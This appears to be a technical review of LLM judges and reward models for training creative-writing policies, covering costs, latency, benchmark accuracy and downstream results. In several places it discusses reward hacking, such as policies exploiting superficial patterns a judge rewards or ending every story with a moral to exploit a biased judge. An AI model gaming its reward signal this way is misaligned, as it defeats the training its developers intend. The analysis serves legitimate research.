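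The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 pairs. Nvidia thought comparing every pair would take too much compute, so it arranged the responses in a ring and had the judge compare each one only with its two neighbours, for a total of 16 comparisons. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which reduces the effect of position bias. The judge gives each response a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. If the scores are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if two stories both score 4 and the pair's ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. A response's reward is the average of its scores from the two comparisons. Because the judge scores responses individually, the average reward can rise during training, unlike an average win rate.

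Nvidia says it uses a generative reward model because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. It cites earlier research for this but reports no test of the claim in its own policy training. The claim is compatible with the Nanbeige team's because the two concern different comparisons. Nvidia prefers a trained generative judge to a scalar reward model, while the Nanbeige team prefers a trained short-verdict model to a general-purpose judge. Neither compares a trained reasoning judge with a trained short-verdict model.

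The responses from Nvidia's policy grew rapidly longer, mostly in the chain of thought. Nvidia doesn't consider this reward hacking, because the judge scored only the final answer. To shorten the responses, it added a small reward for being shorter than the rest of the group, and a bonus for the shortest response if its quality score was high enough. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

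On Arena-Hard V2, the finished model scored 72.1 on difficult requests, compared with 49.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model of similar size. On creative writing it scored 63.2, behind the Qwen model's 66.0. A compute-intensive reasoning judge thus did not guarantee an advantage in fiction, although the two models differ in much more than their judges.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another Nvidia report, the developers used the same kind of judge but compared all pairs of responses to make the training signal more reliable. In the other project, Nvidia reduced the compute needed for a reasoning judge by making fewer comparisons. It did not shorten the judge's verdict in either project.

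*UniCreative* makes a similar case for creative writing in particular, arguing that comparison reduces biases such as a preference for long answers and that the judge's written critique makes reward hacking harder. The Nanbeige team, by contrast, claims that a judge that writes no critique strongly resists hacking.

ByteDance uses both kinds of judge for different tasks. Its short-verdict verifier for mathematics outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a solution matches the known answer, and a second verifier reasons before giving a verdict. On 456 hand-labelled cases, the short-verdict verifier was right 82.7% of the time and the reasoning verifier 99.3%. The team chose cases that the short-verdict verifier couldn't judge reliably, so the gap on ordinary problems is probably smaller. The team concludes that reasoning makes the verifier harder to exploit and is worth the considerable extra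 computation.

That conclusion may not apply to stories. A verifier can calculate that 2¹⁹ equals 524,288, but no calculation can determine which of two endings is better, however much reasoning the judge writes out.

### Combining several rewards

Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5, combines three kinds of reward for general tasks, including writing and role-play. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Outcome reward models, which score the finished response, give consistent scores and make training efficient, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns they reward. Generative reward models are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more.

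Zhipu AI gives no separate results for the three components. Its point about variance still matters, because GRPO can magnify random differences between scores. Zhipu AI also includes responses written by human experts in the policy's training, because it finds that training only on model-written text leads to verbose and formulaic prose. A better judge wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, since without the expert responses the policy can learn only from what it writes itself.

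Tencent's RLMR, a method for training models on creative writing, uses a pointwise Bradley-Terry model trained on 200,000 labelled samples. A scalar reward model like this writes no reasoning, so it avoids the delay that the Nanbeige team objects to. Avoiding that delay is therefore a reason to drop the chain of thought, but not a reason to compare two responses instead of scoring one.

Xiaomi, by contrast, has deliberately increased the computation it spends on judging. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the judge's share of the cost of reinforcement learning at 12.7% for the larger of two models. The paper does not list fiction among the task categories for this training. The closest category is the open-ended design of websites, games, slides and other visual work, where many different results can be good and fixed rules capture aesthetic quality poorly.

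For these tasks, the Xiaomi team first developed criteria for judging each design alone: whether it runs, follows the request, has an intact layout and meets a basic aesthetic standard. Once the criteria were stable, the team added a groupwise judge, which compares all the designs in a rollout group and identifies the clearly stronger and weaker ones. This judge can separate 16 working websites that the criteria might score almost the same, but on its own it would also reward the best of 16 broken ones.

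Xiaomi also has a method that needs no judge. For open-ended tasks where its researchers found it hard to design a reliable reward, they fine-tuned a teacher model on high-quality synthetic examples. The policy then wrote its own continuations, and the teacher's token probabilities guided its training. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but the result depends on how good the teacher is.

### Separating the judge from the rest of the training

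The reports show that developers have trained models successfully with several different designs. Reasoning judges are fast enough for at least one developer, Nvidia, which used one with 235 billion parameters to train a much smaller model. The reports rarely show that the choice of judge caused an improvement, because developers usually change the data, the amount of training and other parts of the process at the same time.

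The Nanbeige team could have isolated the effect of its pairwise stage by starting two runs from the same version of the policy, with the same prompts and number of steps, and changing only the judge. Even then, a difference between its pointwise and pairwise models might have come from their training data. The team would also have needed a run with a general-purpose judge supplying the reward to test the original argument for replacing such judges.

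Xiaomi ran a controlled comparison, but only on programming. It trained the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model with and without a groupwise judge that ranks the solutions that pass software tests. Without the judge, the model's attempts quickly grew longer, more of them reached the length limit, and the pass rate became difficult to improve. With the judge, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, and length grew only gradually. This is good evidence that groupwise judging helped on those tasks. However, both runs used tests to separate working code from failures, and there is no such test for stories.

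A controlled comparison also needs an evaluator that doesn't simply share the training judge's preferences. Lei and colleagues chose Qwen-Plus to judge long-form writing partly for this reason. Many benchmarks use GPT and Claude models as judges, and the researchers expected biased results if a GPT model also supplied the training reward. They also chose Qwen-Plus for its low price and short time to first token, so they addressed cost by using a cheaper general-purpose judge rather than training a replacement.

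## What each kind of judge costs in money and time

The Nanbeige team gave time as one reason to replace a general-purpose judge with a short-verdict pairwise model. A short verdict cuts almost all of the judge's output, but comparing stories in pairs doubles the text the judge reads in each call and often adds calls. Whether the switch lowers the total cost depends on how many comparisons the developer makes and how much more it costs to write a token than to read one.

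### Reading is parallel, writing is sequential

A language model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, but writing is slower. When a judge reads two stories, all the tokens already exist, so the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model can process thousands of them at once. When the judge writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so a 1,000-token critique takes 1,000 steps in a row. At every step, the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory to add one token. Developers can use each fetch for many critiques by having the judge write them at the same time, but no single critique finishes sooner.

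At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token critique takes 20 seconds and a 5-token verdict takes 0.1 seconds. A judge that uses the probability of "yes" as the reward doesn't need to generate any text, because the model computes that probability when it finishes processing the prompt.

The slowest judgement affects training time more than the average one, because in ordinary GRPO training the policy can't update until every story in the batch has its reward. One long critique can leave the other GPUs idle. In an early version of the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained, 5 to 10% of outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped writing. Further training brought this below 1%. A batch of 64 prompts with eight stories each needs 512 pointwise judgements, and if 1% of judgements ran to the length limit, the chance of at least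 one in the batch would be over 99%. With Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens, the batch would then wait about 82 seconds instead of 20.

Pairwise judging also adds a delay when it compares two stories from the same group, because both must be finished first. A pointwise judge can start on the first finished story while the policy is still writing the others. Comparing each story with a reference written before training avoids the delay.

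### A worked example with eight stories

Suppose the policy writes eight stories of 1,000 tokens each. The writing prompt and the judge's instructions take up 200 tokens, a reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens including its verdict, and a short verdict takes 5 tokens. The judge reads everything again in each call.

A pointwise judge makes eight calls and reads 1,200 tokens in each. A pairwise judge reads 2,200 tokens per call. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 8 × 7 = 56 calls, while comparing seven stories with the eighth in both orders takes 14. The table also includes designs with one comparison per story, such as Nvidia's ring of neighbouring responses or comparing each story with a reference from outside the group. The last column prices every judge at the rates Lei and colleagues list for Qwen-Plus, which are $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written.

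| Judge | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of judging 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, short verdict | 8 | 9,600 | 40 | $3.89 |
| Pointwise, reasoning | 8 | 9,600 | 8,000 | $13.44 |
| One comparison per story, short verdict | 8 | 17,600 | 40 | $7.09 |
| One comparison per story, reasoning | 8 | 17,600 | 8,000 | $16.64 |
| One reference from the group, both orders, short verdict | 14 | 30,800 | 70 | $12.40 |
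| One reference from the group, both orders, reasoning | 14 | 30,800 | 14,000 | $29.12 |
| All pairs, both orders, short verdict | 56 | 123,200 | 280 | $49.62 |
| All pairs, both orders, reasoning | 56 | 123,200 | 56,000 | $116.48 |

All of the saving comes from leaving out the critique. For the same kind of verdict, every pairwise design costs more than judging the stories one at a time. A reasoning judge that compares all pairs, for example, costs almost nine times as much as a pointwise reasoning judge. A developer who cared only about cost would therefore choose a scalar reward model.

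Let k be the cost of writing a token divided by the cost of reading one. The pointwise reasoning judge and the short-verdict model that compares all pairs cost the same when

9,600 + 8,000k = 123,200 + 280k

which gives k ≈ 14.7. All-pairs judging is therefore cheaper only if a written token costs more than about 15 times as much as a read one. With one reference from the group, the threshold falls to 21,200 / 7,930, or about 2.7. The three commercial models whose prices and response times Lei and colleagues compared charge 3, 4 and 5 times as much for writing as for reading. At those rates, the single reference saves money and all-pairs judging doesn't. The saving is 8% at Qwen-Plus rates and 37% at those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the ratio of 5.

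These thresholds depend heavily on how much the old judge wrote. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of a reasoning judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before the verdict. The example's 1,000 tokens are close to the longest average. If the judge wrote only 200 tokens per story, the single reference would need a ratio of about 14 to break even. A developer could then save more by prompting the existing judge for a shorter critique, although in Liu and colleagues' tests the judges that wrote less also agreed less with the reference evaluator.

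Longer stories also favour pointwise judging. The policy in Writing-RL can write up to 10,000 tokens. With stories of 5,000 tokens and critiques of 1,000, judging against a single reference breaks even at a ratio of about 13. Larger groups make all-pairs judging worse. With 16 stories of the original length, its break-even ratio rises from about 15 to 34, while the ratio for a single reference hardly changes.

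Caching, by contrast, lowers the all-pairs threshold. If two calls begin with the same text, the server can reuse its computations for that text. Each story comes first in seven of the 56 comparisons, so the judge needs to process it in that position only once. This cuts the tokens processed from 123,200 to 64,200 and lowers the threshold to about 7, assuming the pointwise judge also reuses the shared prompt.

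A judge that costs more to run can still return rewards sooner. The short-verdict model that compares all pairs does about seven times as much arithmetic as the pointwise reasoning judge, because it processes seven times as many tokens. But its 56 calls are independent, so a developer with enough spare GPUs can run them all at once and have the rewards before the reasoning judge has finished its first critique. If the number of GPUs is fixed, the calls have to queue.

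### Pairwise training that took six times as long

Liu and colleagues report that, with the same computing resources, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one. Their pairwise judges were versions of the open model Qwen3-8B, and the policy was Llama-3.1-8B. The standard group size was eight responses, and each response's reward was its win rate against the other seven.

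The size of the slowdown is plausible. A group of eight responses needs eight pointwise judgements, but 28 pairwise comparisons if the judge sees each pair once, or 56 if it sees both orders. That is 3.5 or 7 times as many calls, each with an extra response to read. Total training time rises by a smaller factor than judging time because generating responses and updating the policy take no longer than before.

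The figure applies to all-pairs judging and can't be applied to designs with one reference or a ring. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for pairwise judges, without separating the reasoning judge from the short-verdict one, though they say the extra computation is a particular burden with reasoning. The figure therefore measures what pairwise comparison adds, and doesn't show how much time a developer gains or loses by replacing a pointwise reasoning judge with a short-verdict pairwise model.

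A pointwise run of 1,200 steps took around 120 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs for the policy and, by default, another 32 for the reasoning judge. A pairwise run with the same number of steps would take six times as long, or a month, so the team did no larger pairwise experiments.

Training a judge takes additional compute, which a developer can avoid by prompting an existing model. Liu and colleagues report that each pass through the labelled examples took about 10 hours on eight GPUs. Their short-verdict judges needed one or two passes, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Their reasoning judges needed two or three passes and then 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, or roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours in total. The higher figure is about a fifth of the 7,680 GPU-hours that one policy run used, and a developer can use the finished judge for many runs. These totals exclude labelling the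 examples with gpt-oss-120b.

### What general-purpose judges charge

Lei and colleagues paid for their judge by the token and reported the cost. Before choosing Qwen-Plus, they compared candidate judges on price, speed and agreement with human judges. DeepSeek-R1's price comes from their separate account of training-data costs.

| Judge | Agreement with human judges | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Delay before the first token |
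|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.82 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 5.35 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | $0.57 | $2.29 | Not given |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.75 | $0.40 | $1.20 | 1.16 s |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 2.19 s |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people most often, but it cost 7.5 times as much as Qwen-Plus per input token and 12.5 times as much per output token. GPT-4o cost more than Qwen-Plus and agreed with people less often. Newer models have replaced these, so the price ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts.

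The delay in the last column is the time until the judge starts to write. It excludes the time spent writing, which a short verdict would cut. The judge in Writing-RL gives a short explanation before its verdict, and a model that starts quickly could still take a long time to finish a long explanation.

A full training run cost $53.50 in judge fees and used eight GPUs for 24 hours. It had about 400 steps with batches of 32 responses, or roughly 12,800 comparisons at 0.4 cents each. Renting the GPUs at an assumed $2 per hour each would cost $384, so replacing this judge with a free one would save only about an eighth of the total. The same number of tokens would have cost between $400 and $670 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the choice of general-purpose model could affect the price more than the length of the verdict does.

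Comparing each response with a single reference, in only one order, kept the judge fee low. Using references from outside the group moved some of the expense to before training. Lei and colleagues spent $608.71 on responses from four commercial and open models, including $375.52 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also used about 76 GPU-hours for the policy's own responses and for scoring. The $608.71 is more than the judge fees for 11 training runs, but later runs can reuse the data.

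### A judge that writes nothing

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, timed two judges in otherwise identical training runs. The policy learned to answer science questions, and the judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. One judge, Qwen3-8B, wrote a 1 if the answer met a criterion and a 0 if it didn't. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model, here the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. This model read the answer and one criterion but wrote nothing, and the probe converted the model's state after the last token into a probability that the answer met the criterion.

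The 8B model took 492 seconds to judge 50 answers on 385 criteria, and the probe judged the same answers in 31 seconds, making it 15.8 times as fast. By the point in training where the researchers compared the policies, the 8B judge had used 24.98 hours and the probe 2.33, a ratio of 10.7. The difference in elapsed time was much smaller. The run with the 8B judge took 11 hours 12 minutes, and the run with the probe took 8 hours 52 minutes, 21% less.

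Xie and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The count of judge time adds up calls that ran simultaneously, so a judge could use almost 25 hours in an 11-hour run. The policy also had to write its answers and update its weights in both runs, which a faster judge doesn't speed up. The same limit applies to money. Judging made up 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 model, so a free judge would have saved at most that share.

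With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the policy trained with the probe, the faster judge, scored 0.643 on the rubrics, and the policy trained with the slower judge scored 0.594. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the probe was better.

It is harder to tell what made the probe fast. The 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters as the 1.7B model. If judging time grew in proportion to size, the smaller model would account for that much of the speedup, leaving a factor of two or three for everything else. The 8B judge was also prompted for one digit with no explanation, so the experiment didn't test the removal of a long critique, which would probably save more time. Both judges were pointwise, and neither evaluated fiction. The result shows that a large saving in judging time can yield only a modest saving in training time.

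Xie and colleagues trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. Grading with a science rubric means checking whether an answer contains something specific, but a probe might need far more data to learn which of two endings readers prefer.

### Savings without timings

Other developers have designed their judging to save computation but have not published how much they saved. Raychev and colleagues used a short-verdict model as their reference evaluator to keep the evaluation feasible. During policy training, they took only one chain of thought from their reasoning judges for each order of a pair, although a majority vote over 5 or 16 had made the judges slightly more accurate. Their training method also kept the number of comparisons low. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, so judging the pair in both orders took two calls, the same number a pointwise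 judge would need.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, consider pairwise ranking of many responses computationally intensive, especially with reasoning. They instead trained a judge that reads the whole group in one call, writes one chain of thought, then scores and ranks all the responses. In the example with eight stories, such a judge would read 8,200 tokens. If it wrote 300 tokens about each story, judging 1,000 groups would cost $6.16 at Qwen-Plus rates, less than half the cost of the pointwise reasoning judge. But it would write those 2,400 tokens as one sequence, which takes more than twice as long as writing a single 1,000-token critique, and one malformed output would leave the whole group without rewards.

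The Nanbeige team also gives no timings for its claim that a general-purpose judge takes a lot of time, but the arithmetic supports the claim for the team's design, which uses one reference written in advance. If the reward model judges each pair once, it costs $7.09 in the example, compared with $13.44 for a pointwise reasoning judge, and it writes 5 tokens in sequence instead of 1,000. Judging both orders doubles the cost to $14.18, which removes the saving in money but not in waiting time. These figures assume the same price per token for both judges. A dedicated reward model is often smaller than the general-purpose model it replaces. In that case, much of the saving would come from its size, and a developer could also use a smaller model without switching to pairs or giving up written reasoning.

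## Which judges agree with human preferences about writing

Researchers usually check whether a judge agrees with readers by measuring its static accuracy on pairs of texts with a known winner, where guessing scores about 50%. The results for creative writing seem to conflict. On one benchmark, written reasoning made trained judges less accurate, while on another the reasoning judges were far more accurate than the others.

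### Predicting Reddit votes

*LitBench* takes its stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. It has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 or later. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, partly because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the newer story had clearly more votes. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

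These precautions mattered. A small scalar reward model trained on nine times as many pairs, but without the timing rule, reached only 65% on the test set. Another, trained without length balancing, reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

With the filtered data, the best scalar reward model picked the more popular story 78% of the time, and a short-verdict model did almost as well. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. Training made the largest difference for small models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% when prompted, 20 points below the best scalar model, which is the same size and from the same family. The researchers gave the prompted judges some advantage by trying six prompts and keeping the most accurate one for each model family. In some of these prompts, they asked directly which story would get more upvotes.

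The researchers also trained judges to write a rationale before the verdict, using rationales from GPT-4.1 as examples. Accuracy fell to 72%, although larger versions reached 74%. The researchers attribute the drop to noise that written reasoning adds to judgments of narrative quality.

### Agreeing with trained annotators

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, collected preferences from annotators instead of from votes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to advertising and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by spotting mistakes. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the remaining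 texts from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

The paper's headline figures are 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for prompted judges and 81.8% for reasoning reward models. The first two are averages, but 81.8% is the English score of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the three reasoning reward models. The table gives averages for all three groups, calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

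| Kind of judge | Models tested | Mean, English | Mean, Chinese | Best model, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Prompted general-purpose judges | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 81.8% |

Averaged over both languages, the reasoning reward models score about 65%, which cuts their lead over the scalar models from 29 points to 12. Most of that lead comes from one model. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best scalar model. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why one did so much better.

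The scalar average is also a weak baseline because one of the four models, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English scores are identical to those of a much larger model in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

Although the judges' average was near 50%, at least some of them weren't guessing. A judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would score within three points of 50% about 95% of the time. The best prompted judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored above that range, so it clearly shares some of the annotators' preferences. OpenAI's o3 scored only 42% on the 600 Chinese pairs, which suggests that it tends to prefer the texts the annotators rejected.

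Among the prompted judges, models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage. Claude Opus 4 scored 61.0% in English with extended reasoning, while Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without it. The prompt asked every judge to justify its choice, so even the judges without extended reasoning gave a short explanation rather than a bare verdict.

Accuracy also varied widely between genres. The best model's score ranged from 65.5% on English role-play to 92.0% on English poetry, and AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Ying and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on shortcuts specific to each genre, but small samples probably account for some of the variation. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B got two right. The English poetry scores imply about 25 pairs, on which a guessing judge could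 easily score between 30% and 70%. Scriptwriting is more convincing evidence of a difference between genres, although it has only about 23 English pairs. Thirteen of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on them, so these judges seem to share preferences about scripts that differ from the annotators'.

### Training and prompting on other benchmarks

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on storytelling, tested judges on 500 pairs of story continuations for which professional screenwriters had picked the winner. It trained pairwise reasoning judges in the same two stages as Jia and colleagues, imitation followed by GRPO. In the first stage, the judges imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 1,400 pairs, only about a third of those available, on which Gemini had agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first. The second stage used other pairs.

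| Judge | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 51.8% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning judge after imitation | 58.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| Reasoning judge after imitation and reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 66.7% | 68.3% |

As prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0%. The best trained judge scored about six points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, though with 500 pairs each score has a margin of error of about four points. The scalar models' low scores are harder to interpret because it's unclear what data the models were trained on. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs labeled by screenwriters, but according to an appendix, the preference data for both kinds of reward model came from language models.

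Training also helped on the benchmark that Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *StoryAlign*. A judge picks the best of four stories on each of 1,133 items, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% when prompted and 75.0% after training on about 100,000 preference pairs. The best prompted judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Existing reward models, mostly trained on general preferences, scored between 14.9% and 49.7%. These figures partly measure agreement with language models, because four models ranked most of the candidate stories before people checked the result. A language model also chose the winner in roughly half of the training pairs.

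The advantage of training almost disappears when the judge has explicit requirements to check. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 answer each of 550 writing requests five times, deleting more of the requirements each time. Answers written with fewer deletions rank higher, so their benchmark, WEval, tests whether a text follows instructions, not whether it is well written. The paper's rank correlations convert to about 97% of pairs in the right order for both a prompted 72-billion-parameter model and a trained model a tenth of its size, compared with 98% for human annotators. A developer therefore has less reason to train a judge for checking requirements than for comparing literary quality.

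### Why the results on reasoning seem to conflict

LitBench compares trained reasoning judges with trained short-verdict models. WritingPreferenceBench includes no trained short-verdict pairwise model, so its reasoning reward models are compared only with scalar models and prompted judges. They could beat both and still lose to a short-verdict model trained on the same data. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but this doesn't explain why reasoning reward models did well on one benchmark and poorly on the other, or why scalar models fell from 78% to about 53%.

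The source of the labels may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. The two prompted judges tested on both did much better on *LitBench*, where they predicted Reddit votes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on *LitBench* but 49.3% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%. Even on English fiction, the genre closest to the Reddit stories, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 40.8%. The labels may not account for the whole drop, because the prompts also differ, and people wrote the Reddit stories while language models wrote the WritingPreferenceBench texts. The labels also don't explain the result on reasoning, since Raychev and colleagues used labels derived from Reddit votes too, and their trained reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than their short-verdict models.

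Length may have raised some scores on WritingPreferenceBench. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the paper describes its pairs as matched for length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, repeats that description. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so much of the gap comes from some very long preferred texts. A judge that favours long texts would benefit from this gap but would gain nothing on *LitBench*. The WritingPreferenceBench paper doesn't report how well a judge would do by always choosing the longer text, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 81.8% comes from length. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, where the median lengths differ by only about 10%.

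How the judges learned to reason explains more. The *LitBench* judges only imitated GPT-4.1's rationales. Imitation trains a judge to reproduce every word of an explanation, and the verdict is only a small part of that text. Reinforcement learning rewards the verdict. In two experiments, judges trained by imitation ended up close to their teacher's accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 70% on *LitBench* and its imitators scored 72%. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Gemini scored 60% and its imitators scored between 58% and 63%. Reinforcement learning then added five or six points. When Raychev and colleagues tested both methods on a 4-billion-parameter judge, imitation also raised static accuracy less than GRPO did.

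This could account for most of the loss on *LitBench*. If reinforcement learning added five or six points there, as it did in *Rewarding Creativity*, the reasoning judges would rise from 72% to about 78%, level with the short-verdict model. This estimate is rough because *Rewarding Creativity* used different stories, and its second stage also used additional labelled pairs.

Training on similar data explains much of the difference in the scalar models' scores. *LitBench*'s models were trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as its test set, while WritingPreferenceBench tested existing models that had not been trained on its annotators' choices. *LitBench* also tested its best model on five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. A scalar model can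 therefore predict one community's votes well and still perform near chance elsewhere. But training on stories isn't always enough, since the scalar models in *Rewarding Creativity* reached only 54%. They may have had too little data, or labels that didn't match the screenwriters' taste.

The evidence supports training a judge on preferences similar to the ones it will have to predict. The evidence on whether that judge should reason is weaker. The experiment by Raychev and colleagues is the closest to a direct comparison. Reasoning judges had higher static accuracy in it, but it used one family of models and labels derived from a single website. None of these benchmarks compares a short-verdict model with a reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning on the same annotators' choices.

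### What static accuracy leaves out

Benchmark pairs usually have a clear winner because the researchers removed the close cases. The winning story leads by at least 25% in votes on LitBench, and by at least one point on a four-point scale on WritingPreferenceBench. The stories in a rollout group come from the same policy and may differ much less, so accuracy on clear cases may overstate how well a judge can rank them.

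Moving to machine-written stories can also weaken a judge. The *LitBench* researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then picked the stories their best scalar model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Crowd-workers compared the two without knowing the scores and chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This figure counts individual readers' choices, so it isn't directly comparable with the 78% on Reddit stories, but it is a small majority given that each pair had the highest and lowest scores among 64 stories. According to an earlier version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

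Xia and colleagues found a related weakness in existing judges, which were less accurate when a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the rejected ones. Training with such a judge would give a policy little reward for writing more like a human author. *LitBench* can't reveal this bias because people wrote both stories in every pair.

The labels are Reddit votes, which measure quality imperfectly because they also depend on humour, the author's reputation and the time of posting. The site's users are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A judge that predicted these votes perfectly would reproduce that audience's voting habits as well as its taste in fiction.

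Static accuracy also doesn't measure how a judge reaches its verdict. A pairwise judge has only two answers to choose from, so it can easily be right for a bad reason. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only correct verdicts can reinforce unreliable critiques. They trained a second model on critiques written by people and used it to check whether the judge's critique covers the important points and gets them right.

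A judge's accuracy doesn't show which mistakes it makes. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two stories 75% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes them by favoring stories that end with a moral. A policy can learn to exploit the second judge by ending every story with a moral. This is one reason a more accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a better writer.

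## Does the more accurate judge train the better writer?

Raychev and colleagues tested this directly by measuring the static accuracy of judges of five sizes, using each judge to train a copy of the same policy, and comparing the resulting stories. The more accurate kind of judge usually trained the lower-rated writer. But the ratings came from a language model closely related to the judges that trained the higher-rated writers, and a second language model showed no clear preference when it compared stories from some of the policies.

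### Five sizes of judge and four sizes of policy

Every judge and policy in the main experiment came from Qwen3, a family of open models. Raychev and colleagues trained their reference evaluator, the large judge that learned from Reddit votes, on 21,000 *LitBench* pairs. It was a short-verdict model with 32 billion parameters (B). They then used its verdicts on about 21,800 pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. At each of these sizes, they trained a short-verdict judge by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates correct answers, and a reasoning judge by GRPO, with a reward for reaching the correct verdict.

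Static accuracy is agreement with the reference evaluator on 1,000 pairs of Reddit stories. The reasoning judge was more accurate than the short-verdict judge at every size. The accuracy of reasoning judges depended heavily on the training method. The 4B version scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's written reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO.

The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO, writing two stories for each of 192 prompts at every step. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the researchers saved a snapshot of the policy's stories on a fixed set of prompts. The reference evaluator compared stories from different snapshots, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

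P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 300 points means an 85% chance. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only differences between ratings from the same fit are meaningful.

### Higher ratings with less accurate judges

The table compares the highest rating each policy reached during training. A positive gap means the short-verdict judge trained the higher-rated policy. The last column converts the gap into the chance that the reference evaluator would prefer a story from that policy.

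| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak rating | 95% interval | Implied win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

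The short-verdict judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. A reasoning judge won only once, with the smallest policy, and that win is within the margin of error. Averaging each run's five best snapshots instead of taking the peak gives the same seven wins and a mean gap of 107 points.

With a 4B judge, the gap increases with policy size, from −35 points for the smallest policy to 302 for the largest. Under the reasoning judge, the ratings of the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training, while those of the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and those of the 8B policy around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but as Raychev and colleagues point out, the curves alone can't establish the cause.

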